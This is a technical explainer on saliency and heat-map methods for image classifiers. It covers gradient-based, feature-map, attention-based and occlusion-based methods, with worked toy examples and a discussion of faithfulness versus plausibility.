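# Saliency maps and heat maps for image classifiers: what they show, where they mislead, and their use in re-ranking with user feedback

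## What a heat map of a classifier's decision is

A saliency map, or heat map, is a coloured overlay that scores each region of an image by its importance to a model's output. Red and yellow usually mark high scores, and blue or no colour marks low ones. Researchers make these maps mostly for image classifiers, which are programs that name what is in a photograph. A classifier contains millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why it labelled a photograph "dog". Heat maps also appear in image search. *InfoCIR* (2026) describes a search system that lays a heat map over a result to connect its regions with words in the user's prompt.

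The term "saliency map" is older than these classifiers. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, trace it to a 1985 model of human attention by Koch and Ullman, in which the map encodes how conspicuous each place in a scene is. A red dinner jacket among black tuxedos scores high on such a map, whatever the viewer's task. Vision scientists still use the term this way. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, study how to estimate where people look in a photograph, and they also draw the result as a heat map. Researchers can check that kind of map against eye-tracking records, but not a classifier's saliency map, which describes a computation inside a program and can be entirely correct while marking a patch of pavement that no person would glance at.

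### From pixels to a ranked list of classes

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Many classifiers take a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid and records how strongly each filter responds at each place, and each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from the others.

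After many layers, a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids of activations in which each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph. ResNet-50, a widely used one, ends with 2,048 feature maps, each seven cells by seven (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *PCNN*). One map might have high values where there is fur and another where there is curved glass, but many have no such clear meaning. Each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, though pixels outside the square also influence it.

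Averaging each feature map over its 49 cells gives a list of 2,048 numbers for the whole image, called the embedding. The average discards the layout of the grid, but it makes images easy to compare, since photographs that look alike tend to have embeddings that are close together. Nguyen and colleagues use the distance between embeddings to find an image's nearest neighbours. Image search commonly works the same way, but *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Dong, Collins and Hoogs, 2019) points out that the representation has no direct meaning for users, so they have trouble understanding why the system behaves as it does.

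The last layer turns the embedding into class scores. In a network like ResNet-50 it multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight for the class and adds up the products. The sum, $S_c$ for class $c$, can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

Sorting the classes by either number gives the same ranked list. The correct class is often near the top without being first. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a 1,000-class network that put the wrong class first on 39.7% of its validation images but left the correct class out of its top five on only 17.7%. Later networks do far better, but the gap between those two figures is the reason to re-order a classifier's list.

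An invented photograph will make the rest easier to follow. A dog leans out of a car window and fills the left half of the picture; the car's side mirror is on the right. A toy classifier with four classes gives these scores:

| Class | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 4.0 | 70% |
| car mirror | 3.0 | 26% |
| cat | 1.0 | 3% |
| bicycle | 0.0 | 1% |

Both columns are loosely called class scores, but they can respond differently to the same change in an image. Suppose that a sticker over the mirror cuts the raw score for "car mirror" from 3 to 0 and changes no other raw score. The raw score for "dog" stays at 4.0, but its probability rises from 70% to 92%. A heat map of the probability can therefore differ from a heat map of the raw score, because the mirror affects only the probability. Simonyan and colleagues worked with raw scores. They noted, when generating images to represent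 a class, that a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall.

One more tool is necessary, the gradient. It is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input changes, with one rate for every input number. If raising one pixel value by 0.01 moves the "dog" score from 4.000 to 4.002, the gradient for that value is 0.2. Near a given photograph $I_0$, the gradient $w$ gives a straight-line approximation to the score:

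$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

For the dog photograph, $w$ has 150,528 entries, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. Simonyan and colleagues took the size of each entry as the importance of its pixel, which gave them a saliency map for one image and one class. The approximation only holds for small changes, so the gradient gives the effect of slightly changing the mirror's pixels but not of removing the mirror. To test the effect of removing it, one can cover the mirror and run the classifier again, which is the approach of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

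### One photograph, many maps

A heat map of this kind explains the score for one class, so it is called a class-specific map. The dog photograph has four class scores and therefore four maps. The "dog" map should mark the left half of the photograph, and the "car mirror" map should mark the right. The software will also produce a "bicycle" map, even though the photograph shows no bicycle.

The "bicycle" map may even look convincing, because many programs stretch the colour scale for each map separately, so that the highest number becomes red however small it is. Agrawal and colleagues describe this problem in maps of eye fixations, where a nearly even spread and a sharp peak can appear equally hot. The same can happen with a classifier's map. The soft edges of the coloured blobs can also mislead, because they come from software smoothing a coarse grid as it enlarges it to the size of the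 photograph. A map made from feature maps has only as many cells as they do, for instance 14 by 14 in the older networks examined in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016).

Maps computed for different classes can look nearly the same. Using a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that earlier methods that trace scores back to individual pixels gave nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". They call a method class-discriminative if its cat map marks the cat and not the dog, and they designed Grad-CAM to do this. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a more extreme example, a photograph of a husky on which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She objects to publishing only the map for the correct class, and the objection seems right, because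 anyone shown the husky map alone would have thought it a good explanation. Computing a second map, for an incorrect class, is an easy way to check for this problem.

### What a viewer may take the map to mean

Saliency methods address only where in an image the evidence for a label lies. If the "dog" map highlights the dog's head and shoulders, a viewer may mistakenly think it also shows why the model chose "dog" or that "dog" is the right answer.

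A heat map does not show why the classifier chose its label. The highlighted region contains fur, ears, a collar and part of the window frame, and the map looks the same whichever of these raised the score. As Rudin puts it, knowing where a network is looking does not tell the user what it is doing with that part of the image. A heat map also assigns each region its own number, which makes most sense if the regions contribute independently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the linearity assumption and are careful not to endorse it. If the "dog" score rises only when ears and muzzle appear together, separate numbers for each cannot express that. The "dog" map also doesn't explain why "dog" scored higher than "car mirror", since that depends on the "car mirror" score too.

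A heat map can't show whether the classifier's answer is right, because it is computed without using the photograph's label. If the photograph came from a catalogue of car parts and were labelled "car mirror", the answer "dog" would be wrong, but the "dog" map would still highlight the dog. Rudin goes further, arguing that because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, the maps for every class could be identical even if the model were always wrong.

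A heat map can only indicate where the evidence for a decision is, and a viewer shouldn't take even that on trust. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others. The claim can be false, but a viewer can test it, for example by erasing the regions marked as important and running the model again.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about models that process text, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and plausible if it convinces people. A heat map only marks regions, so it is faithful if it marks exactly the regions the model's output depends on, and plausible if it marks the regions a person would expect to matter, whether or not the model uses them.

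*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a deliberately bad classifier for distinguishing wolves from huskies. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. A map that highlights the snow and leaves the animal dark is faithful to this classifier but thoroughly implausible, and a viewer could easily blame the map for the classifier's defect. Most people would prefer a map that traced the animal's muzzle and ears, which would be plausible but unfaithful and would hide the classifier's reliance on the background.

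You can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't test faithfulness at all, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the interpretation. They also reject testing whether a map helps people do their work. In their thought experiment, a heat map over a text marks random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the map than without it, since sensible-looking maps would accompany correct answers. Yet the marked words would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. The case is fictional and extreme, but it shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate evidence.

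Complete faithfulness is probably too much to ask. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would just be the model itself, and Selvaraju and colleagues say nearly the same. Rudin would have people stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones from the start, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues look for a map that is reasonably faithful and reasonably interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across models, tasks and even inputs. This seems the workable position for heat maps, because a map that captures most of what drives the "dog" score can still be useful, provided someone has measured how much it misses.

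### Re-ranking images and re-ranking classes

Heat maps often appear beside ranked lists, where "re-ranking" can mean re-ordering either images in a search or classes for a single image. *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Vasu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a search system that returns images similar to a query image. The user marks results as relevant or not (relevance feedback), and the system uses those marks to re-order the images. In classification, re-ranking might move "car mirror" above "dog" in the list of classes for an image.

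Nguyen and colleagues re-rank classes without heat maps or user feedback. They take the classifier's ten most probable classes and, for each, fetch the training image most similar to the input. A second network scores from 0 to 1 whether the two images belong to the same class, and they multiply the classifier's probability for that class by this score. If the dog photograph scored 0.3 against the most similar dog image and 0.9 against the most similar car mirror image, "dog" would fall to 0.21 and "car mirror" would rank first with 0.23.

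Image classification and image search need different heat maps. A search result has no class score to explain, because it is retrieved based on the distance between its embedding and the query's. Vasu and colleagues therefore map how much each region of a result contributes to its similarity to the query, and note that a map of classification probability doesn't apply there. If someone searches with a picture of a car mirror and gets back the dog photograph with the dog highlighted, the system has matched the wrong thing. On a class-specific map for "dog", the same highlighting would be the desired result.

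## Maps computed from gradients and internal features

Someone who has a network's weights can compute a saliency map without covering any part of the photograph. Some methods use gradients to trace a class score back to individual pixels. Others add together the coarse feature maps near the output, and methods for vision transformers can also use attention weights. All of these methods need activations or gradients from inside the network, so they don't work on a classifier that outsiders can only send photographs to.

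### Gradients at the pixels

A plain gradient map scores each pixel by the size of the gradient of the raw class score $S_c$. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues keep whichever of its three gradients is largest in size:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{r} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijr}} \right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $r$ is its red, green or blue channel. The map has the full resolution of the photograph. Simonyan and colleagues expected its bright pixels to lie on the object, and they roughly do. In a 2013 competition, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects. A gradient map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they first had to expand the highlighted area with a colour-segmentation program. With five guesses per image, they failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but its training data, unlike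 theirs, included boxes.

Plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the gradient itself is jumpy. They changed a photograph so slightly that no person could see the difference. The network classified every version correctly, yet the gradient for a single pixel swung widely from one version to the next. Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph $n$ times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

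$$\hat{M}_c(I) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(I + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. With 50 copies, the map is cleaner than a plain one and the same size, but it takes about 50 times as much computation.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, including those for a random sample of 200 images, so they could claim only which maps looked best. They concede that the scattered pixels that make up the speckle might matter to the network. If so, SmoothGrad makes the map more plausible but less faithful. Display choices also have a large effect. A few pixels have such extreme gradients that the rest of the map can come out almost black unless the program caps those values. Most programs also drop the sign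 of the gradient. This helps with photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign, but it hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

### Adding up gradients from a baseline

Plain gradients have another defect, which averaging over slightly noisy copies usually won't cure. Once a network has seen plenty of evidence for a class, a little more or less of it may not change the score at all. The gradient is then close to zero exactly where the evidence is strongest. This is known as saturation, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable:

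$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

In a simple example, $x$ is the amount of fur in a picture and $f$ is the "dog" score, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns the fur no importance, although the score would fall from 1 to 0 without it. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives $2 \times 0 = 0$.

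Their method, Integrated Gradients, takes an extra input: a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black one. The program blends gradually from the baseline to the photograph, computes the gradient at each step, and adds the gradients up. For pixel value $i$ and a network output $F$,

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

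In the fur example, the baseline is 0 and the blended input is $2\alpha$. The slope of $f$ is 1 until $2\alpha$ reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance from the baseline gives the fur $2 \times ½ = 1$, the whole score.

In Integrated Gradients, the pixel values always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the network gives the dog photograph a "dog" probability of 0.70 and gives the black image 0.01, the pixel values in the map sum to 0.69. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness can be used to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total, and they advise adding steps if it doesn't match.

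The weak point is the baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the photograph has the same colour as the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets no credit whatever the network does with it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a killer whale whose black parts stay dark on the map. Switching to another solid colour only moves the blind spot. The article tries several alternatives, and each has a cost:

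- The valid image farthest from the photograph has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph and so hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy is an intuitive picture of missing detail, but pixels that resemble their neighbours get too little credit.
- Random noise matches some pixels by chance, so one has to average over many noise images.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes an earlier fix that averages the maps from a black and a white baseline, and proposes a method that doesn't require choosing a separate baseline. The map also depends on the path from baseline to photograph. A straight blend brightens all pixels at the same rate. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) instead brings in the least important features first, which left less noise outside the object in its example of a flower pot.

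Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms, which are conditions that any fair division of the score should meet. One axiom requires that if the photograph and the baseline differ in a single value and the outputs differ, that value gets some credit. Plain gradients break this rule, as the fur example shows. Another requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same map. They also argue that the straight path is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of methods.

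It isn't clear how much the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients helps a viewer. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1. Another rule, from economics, averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective, and the same must be true for two pixels that affect the score only in combination.

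### Weighting the feature maps

Pixel-level maps are detailed but rarely separate one class from another. Methods that stop at the last feature maps give up the detail and usually separate the classes well. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that some networks produce such a map almost for free. In these networks the class score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps. Let $A^k$ be feature map $k$, $Z$ its number of cells and $w_k^c$ its weight for class $c$. The order of the sums makes no difference, so one can do the weighting first, cell by cell:

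$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The formula leaves out a constant called the bias. The inner sum $M_c$ is the class activation map, which has one number per cell. The average of these numbers is the class score. Each class has its own weights and so its own map. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

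The formula is exact for the last grid, but only networks built this way can use it. Several popular networks of the time ended in extra layers that mixed all the cells together. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added the averaging step and trained the networks further on 1.3 million images. Accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points, but the error of the older AlexNet rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they added two convolutional layers to bring it back down. ResNet-50 already has the required final layers, so it needs no changes.

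Grad-CAM removes the restriction. In place of the learned weight it uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, averaged over the cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \max\!\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

Grad-CAM also takes a photograph and a class, and it produces a coarse grid with all negative values set to zero. It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its features respond to things like object parts and still have a position in the image. Maps from earlier layers separate the classes less well. When they drew boxes from the maps, the error for the top guess was 56.5% with Grad-CAM on an unaltered network and 57.2% with class activation mapping on the rebuilt version. The unaltered network also classified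 images more accurately.

### A Grad-CAM map by hand

A tiny network with two 2×2 feature maps, applied to the photograph of the dog and the car mirror, illustrates the effects of averaging and clipping. The fur map responds to fur and to some grass at the bottom right. The glass map responds to the mirror. In this network, unlike in the earlier toy classifier, glass counts against "dog".

| | Top left (dog) | Top right (mirror) | Bottom left (dog) | Bottom right (mirror, grass) |
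|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur map | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient of "dog" score, fur map | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Glass map | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient of "dog" score, glass map | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM before clipping | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM after clipping | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation, cell by cell | 6 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

The four gradients average 1 for the fur map and −1 for the glass map, so each cell's Grad-CAM value is its fur value minus its glass value: $3 - 0 = 3$ at the top left, $0 - 3 = -3$ at the top right, $1 - 0 = 1$ at the bottom left and $2 - 1 = 1$ at the bottom right. Clipping then changes the −3 to 0.

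After clipping, the mirror, which lowered the "dog" score, has the same colour on the map as a patch of sky that had no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues clip because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and because their maps located objects less accurately without clipping. These are good reasons if the aim is to find the dog, but weaker ones if the aim is to explain why "dog" and "car mirror" received similar scores, since the evidence against "dog" is part of that explanation.

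The averaging causes a different error. This network gives zero weight to fur on the right side of the picture (the zeros in the table), but the averaged weight of 1 applies to the whole fur map. As a result, the grass at the bottom right is as bright as the dog at the bottom left, even though the grass cell lowered the score by 1.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and fixed it by leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient (the symbol $\odot$ means cell by cell) and then adds up the feature maps:

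$$H_c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The last row of the table is the HiResCAM map before clipping. If the toy network computes its score by multiplying each cell by its own weight and adding the products, the row sums to the "dog" score, $6 - 3 + 2 - 1 = 4$. After clipping and rescaling, the HiResCAM map matches the Grad-CAM map in three cells and correctly leaves the fourth dark. On real photographs, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM's highlighted areas were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's. In one example, the Grad-CAM map made it look as if a network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while the HiResCAM map also marked other parts of the scene.

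The proof for HiResCAM covers networks with a single layer of weights after the last feature maps. Many of these networks, including ResNet-50, average each feature map before that layer. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a feature map, so class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same picture. HiResCAM therefore has a proven advantage over Grad-CAM only for networks that feed the individual cells straight into a final layer. In networks with several layers after the feature maps, such as the VGG family, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM can differ, but the proof covers neither. Even a heat map that is exact for the cells of the last feature maps is not exact for the photograph, because each cell depends on pixels outside its own square.

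### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer has tokens (lists of numbers) instead of feature maps of this sort. It has one token per image patch, plus a class token, from which the last layer computes the class scores. A common model divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. In each layer, the attention weights set the proportions in which a token blends information from all the tokens, including itself. The weights are never negative, and each token's weights add up to 1. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, and programs that make maps often average them.

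The simplest attention map arranges the class token's last-layer attention weights for the 196 patches in a grid. It requires no computation beyond the forward pass. But by the last layer, each patch's token also contains information from other patches, so a high weight on the mirror's token may mean that the network is using information from the dog.

Attention rollout tries to trace the information back to where it started. Let $T^{(l)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, with one row per token, and let $E$ be the identity matrix, which represents each token carrying its own numbers forward. Rollout averages the two and multiplies the layers together:

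$$\hat{T}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(T^{(l)} + E\right), \qquad R = \hat{T}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{T}^{(2)}\, \hat{T}^{(1)}$$

The class token's row of $R$ is the map. Suppose that in the first of two layers the mirror token attends only to the dog token and the others attend only to themselves, and that in the second the class token attends only to the mirror token. Last-layer attention puts all the weight on the mirror. Rollout mixes each token equally with what it attends to, so the mirror token is half dog and half mirror after layer 1. In layer 2 the class token takes half of its content from the mirror token, which gives dog and mirror ¼ each and leaves ½ with the class token. This equal mixing is a convention, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes rollout as empirically motivated and without theoretical justification.

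Both kinds of map are the same for every class, so the "dog" map and the "bicycle" map are the same picture. The network computes its attention weights during the forward pass, before it has any class scores, and neither method uses the last layer's weights, which are the only ones that differ between classes. Attention weights also have no sign, so a large weight on the mirror shows that information flowed from there, but not whether it counted for or against "dog".

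Gradients bring the class back in. Gradient attention rollout weights each attention value by the gradient of the chosen class score before it combines the layers. Versions differ in detail; a typical one sets negative products to zero and averages over the parallel sets $h$:

$$\hat{T}_c^{(l)} = E + \operatorname{mean}_h \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial T^{(l,h)}} \odot T^{(l,h)} \right)$$

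If more attention to the mirror would raise the "car mirror" score and lower the "dog" score, the mirror's weight stays in the "car mirror" map and is removed from the "dog" map. Like Grad-CAM, this method loses negative evidence. Grad-CAM also works on transformers if the patch tokens are treated as cells of a feature map. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the strongest class-specific methods for the breast MRI classifier that Poolpol and colleagues studied.

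### Keeping only what the prediction needs

All the methods so far spread credit over every feature map or token, including hundreds that hardly matter. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a small set that is enough on its own to keep the prediction. It adapts delta debugging, which programmers use to cut an input that crashes a program down to the part responsible. DD-CAM sets groups of feature maps to zero and reruns only the end of the network. If the top class stays the same, it discards the group for good. If no group can be discarded, it tries smaller groups. For transformers, it does the same with patch tokens and always keeps the class token.

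Suppose a network has eight feature maps and needs only numbers 2 and 4. Zeroing 1 to 4 changes the prediction, so they stay. Zeroing 5 to 8 doesn't, so they go. Neither half of the remaining four can go, so DD-CAM tests maps one at a time and removes 1 and later 3. It stops when removing either remaining map would change the prediction. Each survivor $k$ then gets a weight proportional to $\delta_k$, the drop in the raw score when DD-CAM zeroes that map alone, and the saliency map is the weighted sum over the surviving set $K$:

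$$w_k = \frac{\delta_k}{\sum_{m \in K} \delta_m}, \qquad D = \sum_{k \in K} w_k A^k$$

Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven related methods on eight networks and report that it came first in 15 of 18 comparisons. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its highlighted regions overlapped with radiologists' boxes more than any other method's, although the average overlap score was only 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. It took about 45 to 165 times as long as Grad-CAM, depending on the type of network. Grad-CAM did very badly on vision transformers in these tests, contrary to what Poolpol and colleagues found on MRI scans. The two papers used different models, images and tests, so they don't establish how well Grad-CAM works on transformers in general.

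DD-CAM's sets are "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single member would change the prediction. A smaller set may still exist, and testing in a different order may produce a different set and heat map. For networks like ResNet-50, in which each feature map adds to the score independently, DD-CAM saves time by testing each map only once. This can produce a set that isn't 1-minimal, although Khadka and colleagues say the guarantee still holds. Suppose three feature maps contribute +2, +2 and −3 to the lead of "dog" over the runner-up, for a total lead of 1. If the positive maps are tested first, both are kept, because removing either would put "dog" behind. The negative map is then removed, because "dog" stays ahead without it. The lead is now 4, so either positive map could also be removed, but that would take a second pass.

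DD-CAM also misplaces the highlight, as in the worked example, because in a convolutional network it keeps or drops whole feature maps and gives each a single weight. If the fur map alone is enough for "dog" in the toy network, the DD-CAM map is the fur map, and the grass at the bottom right is brighter than the dog at the bottom left. The search also preserves only the top class, so it produces no map for "car mirror" in second place. A user would want that map when deciding whether the classifier has ranked the two classes in the wrong order.

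## Maps computed by covering parts of the image

Someone without access to a classifier's gradients or feature maps can still cover part of an image and run the classifier again. If the "dog" score drops sharply when a grey square hides the dog's head, the score depended on something under the square. In image search, similarity-based saliency maps (SBSM) use the same method but measure changes in a result's similarity to the query instead of changes in a class score.

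An image with only two cells, A and B, is enough to compare the main methods, because there are only four ways to cover it. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for one class:

| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.8 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.1 |

In this example, the blank image scores 0.1. Revealing A adds 0.7 and revealing B adds 0.1, whether or not the other cell is visible, so it seems natural to call these amounts the contributions of the two cells.

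### Sliding a block over the photograph

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used a grey square to find out whether a classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. The square moves across the photograph in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom, and the classifier runs once at each stop. If $f(I)$ is the score of the chosen class and $I_{\setminus r}$ is the photograph with block $r$ covered, the importance of the block is the drop in the score:

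$$D(r) = f(I) - f(I_{\setminus r})$$

In the two-cell image, covering A shows that it contributes $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and covering B shows that it contributes $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) points out that some programs colour each region by the score that remains after covering it. On such a map, the most important regions have the lowest numbers. The same source includes a second picture showing which class ranks first when each region is covered. For one photograph of an Afghan hound, this picture showed that the classifier confused the hound with "ice lolly".

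Covering one block at a time fails when the photograph contains more evidence than the classifier needs. If the score in the example were instead 0.9 whenever at least one of cells A and B was visible, covering either cell alone would change nothing. Both cells would get a value of 0, although the score depends entirely on them. Gradient maps have the same problem when the score saturates. The obvious remedy is to cover several parts at once.

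### Fitting a simple model to segments

LIME, which comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (the source of the wolf and husky example), does this with irregular pieces of the photograph. A separate program first cuts the image into segments, which are groups of connected pixels with similar colour or texture. LIME then makes many copies of the photograph, hides a random selection of segments in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. Finally it looks for a simple sum that predicts the scores. Let $z_{nj}$ be 1 if segment $j$ is visible in copy $n$ and 0 if it is hidden, and let $f_n$ be the score of that copy. LIME chooses weights $w$ that make the following total as small as possible:

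$$\sum_n \pi_n \Big( f_n - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_{nj} \Big)^2$$

The factor $\pi_n$ is larger for copies closer to the original photograph. Versions of LIME usually also limit the number of segments with non-zero weights. The weight $w_j$ becomes segment $j$'s value on the map. It can be negative, so LIME can mark evidence against a class.

The fit is perfect for the original two-cell image, with $w_0 = 0.1$, $w_A = 0.7$ and $w_B = 0.1$. For the version in which either cell is enough, a fit that counts all four copies equally gives each cell 0.4. That is better than 0, but the simple model is wrong about every copy. For instance, it predicts 1.1 for the full image, whose true score is 0.9. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make the related objection in *RISE* that a linear model can fit fairly well close to one photograph and still not represent a sufficiently complex classifier faithfully.

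LIME's other weakness is its segments. It never refines them, so if one segment contains both the dog's ear and a strip of window frame, the two get the same colour. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites work on brain scans in which LIME did poorly because the segments had no medical meaning.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE needs neither segments nor a fitted model. It multiplies the photograph by thousands of random masks, which leave some areas visible and darken others, and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which that pixel was visible. For pixel $\lambda$, masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ and the symbol $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication,

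$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\, \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by filling a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros at random, enlarging it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photograph, and cutting out a photograph-sized piece at a random position. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges, and the random position keeps the grid from showing up in the map. They don't switch pixels on and off independently because tiny scattered changes can make a classifier's scores change sharply, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous.

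One example in "RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" is a photograph of several sheep for which a ResNet-50 network also predicted "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. The paper suggests that the training data may have contained few black sheep, but the map can't confirm this.

In the two-cell image, let each cell be visible half the time, independently of the other. Cell A is visible in two of the four equally likely images, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, so its value is their average, 0.85. Cell B's value is the average of 0.2 and 0.9, or 0.55. These numbers are not the contributions of the cells. B adds only 0.1 to the score. The rest of its 0.55 consists of the 0.1 that a blank image scores and half of A's 0.7, because A is visible in half of the images that show B:

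$$0.55 = 0.1 + 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.7$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes RISE as the mean prediction when a pixel is included. The pixel's contribution is that mean minus the mean prediction when the pixel is hidden, which is $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$ for A and $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.1$ for B.

The RISE map still ranks A above B, and a stretched colour scale would make A red and B blue. But B's value does not mean 55% of anything, and it makes no sense to add the two values, which sum to 1.4 for an image that scores 0.9. A third cell with no influence would get 0.5, the average score over all masks, and a cell that lowered the score would still get a positive value.

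Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE ranked pixels better than LIME, a sliding block and Grad-CAM on the ImageNet photo collection. They judged the rankings by how quickly the class probability fell when they removed the top pixels and rose when they put them back. The methods didn't use equal amounts of computation, since RISE used 8,000 masks on ResNet-50 and LIME used 1,000 samples.

### Looking again where the first map was bright

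RISE uses most of its masks on parts of the photograph that turn out not to matter. *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (Vasu and Long, 2019) concentrates the sampling on the parts that matter more. It first makes a coarse map by moving a window 45 pixels wide over the image in steps of 8 pixels and combining the results with RISE's formula. It then keeps only the places that score above a threshold, draws new masks there with a smaller window and smaller steps, and repeats. The user can stop early and accept a rougher map.

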